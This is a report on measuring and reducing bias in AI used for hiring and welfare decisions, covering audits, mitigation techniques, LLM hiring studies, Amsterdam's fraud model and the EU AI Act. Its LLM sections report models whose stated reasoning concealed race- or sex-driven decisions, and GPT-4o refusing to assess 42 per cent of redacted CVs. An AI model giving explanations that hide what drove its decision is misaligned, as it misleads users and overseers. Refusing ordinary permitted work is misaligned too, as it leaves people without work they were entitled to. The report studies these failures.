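Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations of generative AI they knew of in October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities, while few studied human interaction or systemic impact. Even the capability tests covered a narrow range. Of 83 evaluations of how systems portray or offend groups of people, 60 covered only text, and about a sixth tested associations between occupations and two genders.

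A larger review, *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), covers AI more generally. It extracted 791 measures of fairness, privacy, trust and other ethical principles from 257 computing papers and recorded which part of an AI system each measure assessed.

| Part assessed | Share of the 791 measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 25.4% |
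| Data or other input | 16.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some measures assess several parts. The categories differ from Weidinger and colleagues' layers, though models, outputs and data fall mainly under the capability layer. A quarter of the measures concern users, but many of these assess how much people trust a system. Of the 367 fairness measures, 87.5 per cent assess the model or its output. The few measures of a full system mostly cover energy use and emissions, and none of the 791 measures addresses cultural, political or wider economic harm.

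Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm a user later experienced. This is a serious gap because people usually measure a model's bias in order to predict harm.

The review covers only some of the research on people and institutions. Rismani, Davis and colleagues (*Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, 2025) searched two computing databases for papers up to August 2023, then added papers from reference lists and expert suggestions. This search would probably miss a sociologist's study of a job centre. The review also counts measures that researchers have proposed or applied in papers, which may differ from those that companies use.

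For companies, the best evidence comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The study scored 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Each received a score from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. A report got 0 if it did not mention an evaluation and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

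Part of this difference probably comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each subject, so they would not have found studies that omitted it, whereas a developer's report that omitted it scored zero. The developers' scores are still low. Only 8 per cent of their reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data or moderate content, which outsiders can hardly study without the company's help.

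Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias. The average score fell from 1.00 in the third quarter of 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. That last figure covers only 11 models, so it may not mark a lasting recovery. In interviews, one developer said that bias was "not a priority right now" and blamed the political climate. The same developer said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

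The survey excludes effects on people and society because these depend on how someone uses a model, so it cannot show how often developers study human interaction or systemic impact. It found that many developers publish little even about their own models.

### An audit of a whole hiring process

Galdón-Clavell's audit of the Barcelona employment agency, Barcelona Activa, is a rare example of an evaluation that follows candidates through a real organisation. It covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each of which pairs a candidate with a vacancy. The process has seven stages:

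1. An employer sends the agency a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and makes the decision.

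Mapping these stages revealed problems that no impact ratio could. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency does not record whether they do, which keywords they use, which profiles a search leaves out or why candidates were shortlisted. It also does not systematically collect results from employers, so if an employer rejected every woman it interviewed, the agency might never find out.

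The overall totals for men and women were nearly equal, but the earlier breakdown by type of job showed less equal shortlists. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men, an impact ratio of 0.786. In real estate and architecture, women were 27 per cent of the candidates matched to vacancies but under 15 per cent of those shortlisted. In healthcare, women's share rose between matching and shortlisting. The vacancies matched to women's profiles also had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men's, and the average was lower for women in 15 of the 20 sectors.

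Galdón-Clavell is only partly right that an audit limited to the model would have missed these results. An ordinary bias audit could have found the gap in mid-salary jobs if it had broken down shortlisting rates by salary. The wider approach was more useful for showing who was missing from the data. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force, but the records contain effectively none. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. An auditor who looked only at the people in the records would not have known to ask why this group was missing.

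The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed over time, from about 6.5 percentage points in men's favour in 2017 to about 1.3 points in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates fell from about 18 to 9 per cent over the same period, perhaps because more candidates were competing for each vacancy. Halving the men's and women's rates would alone have reduced the gap to a little over 3 points. The rest of the fall suggests that women's chances relative to men's improved too. If the numbers of men and women were about equal, the women's rate rose from roughly 0.7 times the men's rate to nearly 0.9 times. But the mix of jobs may also have changed, and the agency documented no deliberate attempt to reduce the gap.

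Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations should monitor fairness continuously and also commission periodic audits. The trend supports this, since audits in 2017 and 2022 would have given very different impressions of the same agency. However, Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, the firm that carried out the audit, and such firms could sell the monitoring.

The audit cannot establish what caused the disparities, because the matching logic is secret and there are no data on candidates' skills or experience. Education may explain part of the gap. Analysts shortlisted candidates with degrees about 40 per cent less often than those with only a secondary education, and around 60 per cent of the candidates with degrees were women. An employer that avoids overqualified applicants for simple jobs would therefore reject more women, even if it had no bias against them.

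Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24 per cent of records have no gender, but also that there are more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would leave only about 3 per cent. The audit also reports that 0.077 per cent of non-EU candidates were forwarded to employers, but it counts 242 non-EU candidates, so even one would be 0.4 per cent. The main gender results are based on very large numbers of records and may well hold once the figures are corrected, but the results by country of origin need checking before anyone relies on them.

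### Inviting users to audit

The Barcelona audit used records about candidates, but candidates had no say in what it measured. In participatory auditing, people affected by a system set the standards and judge the system against them. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) tried this with a search engine in *All Eyes on the Ranker*. They used posters and mailing lists at a Scottish university to recruit 21 people for three two-and-a-half-hour workshops. Most were students or researchers, though the group included a retired educator and a service designer.

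Participants wrote down what they wanted from search results, such as relevance and freedom from commercial influence. They then searched a copy of Wikipedia for "famous doctor" with two ranking programs. One matched keywords and gave poor results. The other, a neural model that takes account of meaning, got a perfect score of 1 on a standard measure of whether relevant pages come first. The participants agreed that its results were relevant, but noticed that nearly all the doctors were men and most were European.

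Rezk and colleagues regard this as a problem that conventional metrics miss. The relevance score did miss it, but they ran no expert audit for comparison, and experts have found similar patterns in image searches for "CEO". The workshop leaders had shown everyone a search for "chemist" beforehand that drew attention to the lack of women and ethnic minorities in the results, so the participants may have been looking for the same thing.

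Participants wanted to know where the articles came from and to have a way to report harmful results. When the researchers gave them filters to make the results more balanced, one participant compared this to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Participants also worried about the effect of seeing mostly Western sources in search after search, which a score for a single search cannot measure.

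For the last task, the researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to Helen Keaney's page, which raised it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. Participants had come to trust the neural model after it did well earlier, and they accepted the ranking until the workshop leaders repeatedly asked them to look closer. An expert who knew of this trick could have tested for it directly, so user workshops are a poor substitute for technical tests of manipulation.

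Each participant received £40, a total of £840. Most of the cost was probably staff time, since the researchers had to build a search engine, run the workshops, and transcribe and analyse the discussions. Recruiting people beyond a university campus, such as migrants looking for work or people without internet access at home, would cost more but make the exercise more useful.

### Too slow and expensive?

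Critics can reasonably object that studies of people and organisations take much longer than benchmarks, cost more and produce results that are hard to compare. A company can run a benchmark overnight and compare the score with last month's. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that designing new evaluation methods was "incredibly time consuming", and another lacked the research staff. The Barcelona audit covered five years of records but provides little information about an agency in Madrid that uses different software. Heavier requirements could also favour large companies, which can afford them more easily.

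Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can study everything around a system. They suggest that an evaluation include at least one technical and one social element, and that evaluators state clearly what they left out. For the CV tool, evaluators could record which recommendations recruiters reject, and for which groups. That would reveal the problem of the 45 men and 35 women with little extra work.

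Cheaper technical tests might also free up money for research with people. Weidinger and colleagues describe using language models to write test questions and judge answers, which is faster than using human raters and spares them from reading abusive material. But they warn that a model may share the blind spots of the system it judges, and they consider simulated participants too unreliable to replace real people in studies of human interaction.

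Model tests are less standardised than the objection implies. Only 26.9 per cent of the measures that Rismani and colleagues reviewed had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers discussed which threshold was appropriate. Two laboratories can run the same benchmark, get comparable numbers and still disagree about whether those numbers are acceptable.

Standardisation matters when someone has a stake in the result. Galdón-Clavell wants regulators to let organisations choose and justify their own methods, because hiring, welfare and policing raise different problems. This would make evaluations more relevant, but it would also let a company pick the method that makes its system look best. Regulators could reduce that risk by specifying what organisations must record, such as the number of people from each group at every stage, the filters staff used and the recommendations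 they overruled. Evaluators could then choose their own analysis, and others could check it against the same records.

Such records would also help employers that are too small to run a field trial, because the seller of the CV tool could combine data from hundreds of them. At present, the organisation with a duty to use the data often does not hold it. Galdón-Clavell points out that the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale, but much of the information about who gets shortlisted stays with the deployer.

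## Reducing bias once it has been found

If an audit finds that the CV tool selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men, the developer can change what the tool predicts, the data it learns from, its training objective, or the cutoff that turns scores into decisions. The employer can change what its recruiters do. Researchers call any such change bias mitigation, and the best choice depends on what causes the gap.

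### Changing what the system predicts

Developers often can't observe the quality they care about, so they train models on a substitute that is easier to record. Many US health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that predicted each patient's future health-care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

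Researchers compared the scores from a program that predicted healthcare costs with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for extra care. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12 per cent more. The program predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, so an auditor who checked its scores against costs would have found nothing wrong.

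Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. When the model predicted total costs, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, they made up 26.7 per cent. A hospital could make this change without considering race when it selects patients.

The larger increase in the paper's summary, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a separate simulation. NIHCM, a US health-care research foundation, explains that the researchers replaced patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the cutoff were equally healthy. The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital could not make the same swaps without selecting patients by race.

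If no better label exists, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* suggests looking at the inputs, because an input that helps to predict a flawed label can make the model worse at predicting what the label stands for. For example, a neighbourhood may help to predict arrests mainly because police patrol it heavily. The seller of the CV tool could drop such inputs, or replace supervisors' ratings with the results of a work test.

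### Reweighting the training data

If the label is acceptable but past decisions favoured one group, the developer can make some records count for more than others in training. The standard formula gives each record the weight

weight = (share of records from its group × share of records with its outcome) / share of records with both

Suppose the CV tool learns from 1,000 past applications. The employer hired 300 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women.

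| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 300 | 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 240 |
| Men, rejected | 300 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.2 | 360 |
| Women, hired | 100 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 | 160 |
| Women, rejected | 300 | 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 240 |

The hiring rate was 50 per cent for men and 25 per cent for women, but after weighting it is 40 per cent for both. During training, a mistake about a hired woman counts twice as much as a mistake about a hired man.

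Resampling has a similar effect without weights. The developer draws 160 records at random from the 100 hired women, so some are repeated, and draws 240 from the 300 hired men. Repeated records add no new information, so if a group is very small, the model may memorise those few people's records.

Neither method guarantees equal selection rates. Every hired woman gets the same weight, so if nearly all of them had unbroken careers, the model can still learn to penalise career breaks. The weights also correct only the old data, so the gap may return or reverse if different people apply next year.

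### Adding fairness to the training goal

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Constrained training looks for the smallest error among models that keep the gap between groups below a limit:

minimise L(θ) subject to |s_A(θ) − s_B(θ)| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the model's average error, s_A and s_B are the two groups' selection rates, and ε is the largest gap between those rates that the developer will accept. A developer who cares more about qualified applicants can compare true-positive rates instead.

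One way to solve this is to turn the limit into a penalty and minimise L + λ × gap:

1. Set λ to zero and train the model as usual.
2. Measure the gap between the groups.
3. Raise λ if the gap is larger than ε, or lower it (but not below zero) if the gap is smaller.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the gap settles at or below ε.

Suppose one model makes errors on 10 per cent of applicants and has a gap of 15 percentage points, while another makes errors on 11 per cent and has a gap of 5 points. Training minimises the error rate plus λ times the gap. When λ is 0.05, the totals are 0.1075 for the first model and 0.1125 for the second, so training selects the first. When λ is 0.2, the totals are 0.13 and 0.12, so it selects the second.

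Most training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, but the number of people selected changes in jumps. Developers therefore often constrain the groups' average scores instead. Two groups can have the same average score but very different numbers above the cutoff, so the developer still has to check how many people are selected from each group.

### Separate cutoffs, and the law

The simplest correction leaves the model alone and gives each group its own cutoff. To select the same share r of every group, the developer chooses the cutoff t_g for group g so that

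share of group g with a score of at least t_g = r

For equal true-positive rates, the developer applies the same formula only to the qualified members of each group.

In the earlier example of two bell curves, group B's average score was 0.3 standard deviations lower, and a cutoff that admitted 10 per cent of group A admitted less than 6 per cent of group B. Lowering group B's cutoff by 0.3 standard deviations admits 10 per cent of both. But an applicant from group B whose score falls between the two cutoffs now gets an interview, while someone from group A with the same score does not.

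Adjusting scores or cutoffs by group is disparate treatment under US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to do this on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Reweighting and constrained training are easier to defend, because they use group membership only during development and the finished tool gives identical CVs identical scores. They still carry legal risk, however. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial disparity, without strong evidence that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion suggests that the federal government would now scrutinize an employer more closely if it chose a model for its effect on one race.

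Article 4a of the EU's AI Act lets companies use ethnicity data to detect and correct bias, but this does not authorize them to prefer one group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each candidate individually. Automatically setting lower cutoffs for women would be hard to reconcile with these rulings.

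### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer may be able to find an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. Such a model would be the kind of alternative that a plaintiff needs in the last step of a US disparate-impact case.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain that alternatives often exist because many models can be equally accurate but disagree about particular people. Training data rarely contain enough information to single out one best model, so small choices, such as which inputs to include, can decide where the errors fall. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 200 of each are qualified:

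| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men rejected | 20 | 40 |
| Qualified women rejected | 60 | 40 |
| Unqualified men selected | 60 | 40 |
| Unqualified women selected | 20 | 40 |
| Total errors | 160 | 160 |
| Men selected | 240 | 200 |
| Women selected | 160 | 200 |

Both models are 84 per cent accurate, but the impact ratio is 0.67 for the first and 1 for the second.

A developer can search for such a model by training hundreds of versions with different random starting points, settings and inputs, discarding those that are less accurate than the current model, and keeping the one with the smallest disparity. Laufer and colleagues generated alternatives at random on real datasets. In some cases this reduced the disparity on new data, sometimes with no loss of usefulness.

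The developer has to test the chosen model on data that played no part in the search, because the best of several hundred models may have scored well by chance. Courts face a harder version of this problem because, as Laufer and colleagues point out, a plaintiff could propose a rule that selects exactly the qualified people in the company's development data and everyone in the later applicant data. This rule would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but no employer could use it. They conclude that courts need a standard of reasonableness as well as numbers, and should ask, for example, whether the alternative is much more complicated than the original.

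They also prove that finding the best alternative is computationally intractable in general, but argue that this is unlikely to stop a company from finding a better model. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether any alternative exists. It defines an alternative as a model that is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. A plaintiff needs a fairer model, but one that is more accurate and no fairer would also qualify.

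### The disputed cost in accuracy

Laufer and colleagues show that most realistic models have room for improvement, so reducing disparity need not make their predictions worse. Much of the research on algorithmic discrimination assumes that it must. That assumption holds for a model that has a disparity and already predicts the label as well as possible.

How far bias can be reduced without losing accuracy depends on the base rates. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants in each group, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B were qualified. Any tool that selects equal numbers from both groups must misclassify at least 300 of the 2,000 people, even with perfect information about who is qualified. The original tool misclassified 270. Equal selection rates would therefore lower accuracy by at least 1.5 percentage points, and probably more. Requiring equal true-positive rates would not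 lower accuracy, because the tool's rates were already equal.

These figures are calculated as if the label were the truth. A model that predicts illness may be worse at predicting costs, but this is not a loss to a hospital that wants to find sick patients. Before accepting that fairness reduces accuracy too much, an auditor should ask what the company means by accuracy.

### Changing the human procedure

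Improving the model does not help if the gap arises after the model makes its recommendations, as with the recruiters who assumed that women would not want night shifts. The employer could make the tool recommend more women, but asking every applicant about night shifts would be simpler. The employer could also require recruiters to write down why they rejected a recommended applicant.

Sometimes an organisation should change the task itself. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that governments worried about fraud might do better to prevent it than to optimise the software that looks for it. A deployer can also correct outcomes while a system is running, as a US court ordered Meta to do with its delivery of housing adverts.

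### Telling a language model not to discriminate

An employer that rents a language model cannot retrain it, so the obvious remedy for bias is to add an instruction to the prompt, which earlier studies had found effective. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated such tests with real CVs from the information technology sector, changing the names to suggest a different race or sex. They tried four instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a short, artificial prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

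The gaps returned when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's careers page, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three companies' models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

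Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gap, but the gap remained after they deleted that language. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the indication of a candidate's race or sex changed, yet its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

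Later studies support the finding that instructions do not reliably reduce bias. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to score 60 Japanese-format CVs under men's and women's names. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a 10-point scale. Telling the models to ignore names and gender reduced the gap to 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from chance. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two other changes to the prompt and found both ineffective. Most of the models it tested rated women as more hireable but recommended paying them less, so an audit of selection alone would have missed the pay gap.

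Hoffstedde and colleagues also replaced names with a neutral marker, which almost eliminated the gap. This was bound to happen, because the marker made the male and female versions of each CV identical. Real CVs contain other clues, as Gaebler and colleagues found. The marker also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42 per cent of the redacted CVs.

### Editing the model's internal representations

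Anyone with access to a model's weights can intervene more directly. As a model reads a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for the direction in which these differ between, say, Black and white candidates. They took the average activations for each group in a set of artificial examples, subtracted one from the other, and rescaled the result to a direction u of length one. They then calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. Whenever the model processes a CV, the edit changes each activation v to

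v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the averages for the two groups were 4 and 2, for example, the edit would move every CV to 3. Karvonen and Marks did this for both race and sex, in every layer of the model.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when race could be inferred only from membership of a college's alumni group, such as Howard's or Georgetown's, although the researchers had derived the directions from other signals. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The bias tests covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, and mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real recruiter would supply.

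Developers can also train a model further on examples of fair behaviour. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared this with internal edits as a way to reduce models' tendency to continue African American English in standard English. The researchers' own edit did better than both a light form of further training and prompt instructions on every measure of bias in all six models, but the edited models still often switched to standard English. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), stronger edits reduce bias further but can also reduce accuracy, so developers have to try a range of strengths.

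These results favour internal edits over instructions, but an employer that uses Claude or GPT over the internet cannot access the model's weights. It depends on the provider to make the edit and can only test the result.

### Overcorrection

A correction goes too far if it shifts a disadvantage from one group to another. The newer hiring studies often, but not always, find this pattern. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reused Karvonen and Marks's CVs on seven models and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black candidates. The models' reasoning did not mention these gaps. By contrast, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates, although the models' internal representations of the groups differed.

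The best evidence on the cause comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026). They tested 29 models on 177 occupations, using profiles that explicitly stated each candidate's traits. Post-trained models selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 per cent more often than otherwise identical white candidates, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. When they compared ten pairs of models before and after post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disability more than doubled.

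Part of this growth may be less troubling than it appears, because a model that selects almost at random cannot discriminate much. Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications either, and post-training increased the weight they gave to qualifications three- to fivefold. But this does not explain why disabled candidates lost while women and Black candidates gained. In the safety training data for one model family, Olmo 3, Wang and colleagues found 34 per cent fewer examples advocating equality for disabled people than examples advocating gender equality, and 40 per cent fewer than examples advocating racial equality. This fits the results, but they did not retrain a model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty would shrink.

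Averages can also hide disadvantages within a group that seems to benefit. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit with more than 360,000 CVs in which leading models scored Black women higher but Black men lower. A developer who reduced the average advantage for Black candidates would further disadvantage Black men.

US discrimination law also covers the newer form of bias, which disadvantages majority groups. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of these groups do not need stronger evidence than others to bring a discrimination claim. An employer should therefore aim for no effect of race or sex and keep testing for gaps in both directions. Karvonen and Marks's edit pursues the same aim by moving everyone to the midpoint.

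### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to follow most of the advice in this field. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained the model and persuaded the city to run their tests on its data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project.

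The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and gave it 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. It consulted Deloitte and its own privacy experts, who approved. It also consulted a council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, whose objections led it to drop some inputs. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

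In the first test, staff reinvestigated recent applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for people with and without Dutch nationality depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

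The data team then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants, and it did the reverse for the other cases. On the test data, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the difference in the share of wrong flags had grown, and so had the disadvantage for full-time parents, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the correction might leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

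In mid-2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying those who should be flagged. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cutoff that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. A higher cutoff could have fixed this, but the reversal is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of them and 12.3 per cent of the men, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12 per cent of the time. The applicants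 may also have differed from those in the old data. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier analysis, which makes the cause harder to find.

The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify such a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. In September 2025 the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry listed the model as out of use, but still described it as choosing cases better than staff did and treating most groups more equally.

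Stopping was reasonable, since the model had failed at both of its aims and was harming people. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases.

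## Technical standards, certificates and the EU AI Act

Amsterdam's officials had to decide for themselves which gap between groups to measure and how small it should be. Nobody has settled those questions for everyone, and no single binding global standard for AI exists. A company that sells AI in many countries may still advertise that its product complies with "global standards". It could mean a certificate for its internal procedures, a voluntary framework, principles that governments have endorsed, or one region's law. A buyer who wants to know whether a tool discriminates has to find out which of these the company means.

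### Certificates, frameworks and principles

One common certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its work with AI, not how well a product performs. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess its systems' risks and effects on people, choose controls and explain any it leaves out, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. BSI, the British standards body, says the purpose of such a standard is to let an organisation show that it has these processes and keeps improving them.

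The certifier's auditors read records and interview staff, but they do not have to run the AI system on test data. Suppose the seller of the CV tool has measured an impact ratio of 0.6 for women, recorded it as a risk, put a manager in charge of it and scheduled a review. The seller could get its certificate without improving the ratio, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on disparities. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line.

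ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what certifiers' auditors must know about AI and how much time they should allow for an audit. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it, which gives buyers more reason to trust an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But the accreditation body examines the certifier, so it has even less direct contact with the CV tool than the certifier does.

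The two organisations also publish technical advice, including a specification on treating unwanted bias (ISO/IEC, 2024). The specification covers a system's life cycle from planning onwards and has a section on acceptance criteria. A developer might find it useful, but a management-system certificate does not show that the developer followed it.

In the United States, many companies refer to the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the national standards institute, published in 2023. Its advice falls under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but they choose the metric and the threshold themselves. NIST issues no certificates for the framework, so "aligned with NIST" is usually the company's own description. The framework can also change with the government. In July 2025, the White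 House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

International principles are even more general. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Both include fairness or non-discrimination but are not legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it, and each can apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or deal with them in another way.

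| Claim | What it attests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Certified to ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has procedures for managing AI and follows them | Whether a particular system treats groups equally |
| Certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier has suitable auditors and methods | The client's AI systems |
| Aligned with NIST's framework | The company says it uses the framework | Everything, unless someone else checks |
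| Consistent with OECD or UNESCO principles | The company shares certain aims | Whether it achieves them |
| CE mark under the EU AI Act | The provider declares that the system meets the Act | For a hiring tool, whether an outsider would agree |

### A hiring tool's route through the AI Act

The AI Act is binding, even on companies outside the EU that sell systems there. Its main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and in August 2027 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the duties excessive and argues that the delay has only postponed the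 problem.

The seller of the CV tool first has to classify it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as a program that only converts CVs to a common format, but never those that profile people, as a tool that scores applicants does. Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. If they rely on it, they must write down their reasoning, give it to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

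The seller must then examine its training, validation and test data under Article 10 for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also represent the people on whom employers will use the tool. Records from a single haulage firm that hired mostly men would be hard to defend. However, the Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. *Standardised bias?*, a paper on the role of Europe's standards bodies, observes that the Act leaves much of the technical detail to those bodies.

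Other articles require the seller to manage risks throughout the tool's life, keep automatic logs, give employers instructions, make human oversight possible and run a quality management system. When it has done all this, it carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a hiring tool, the seller does this itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
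2. It compares the technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems.
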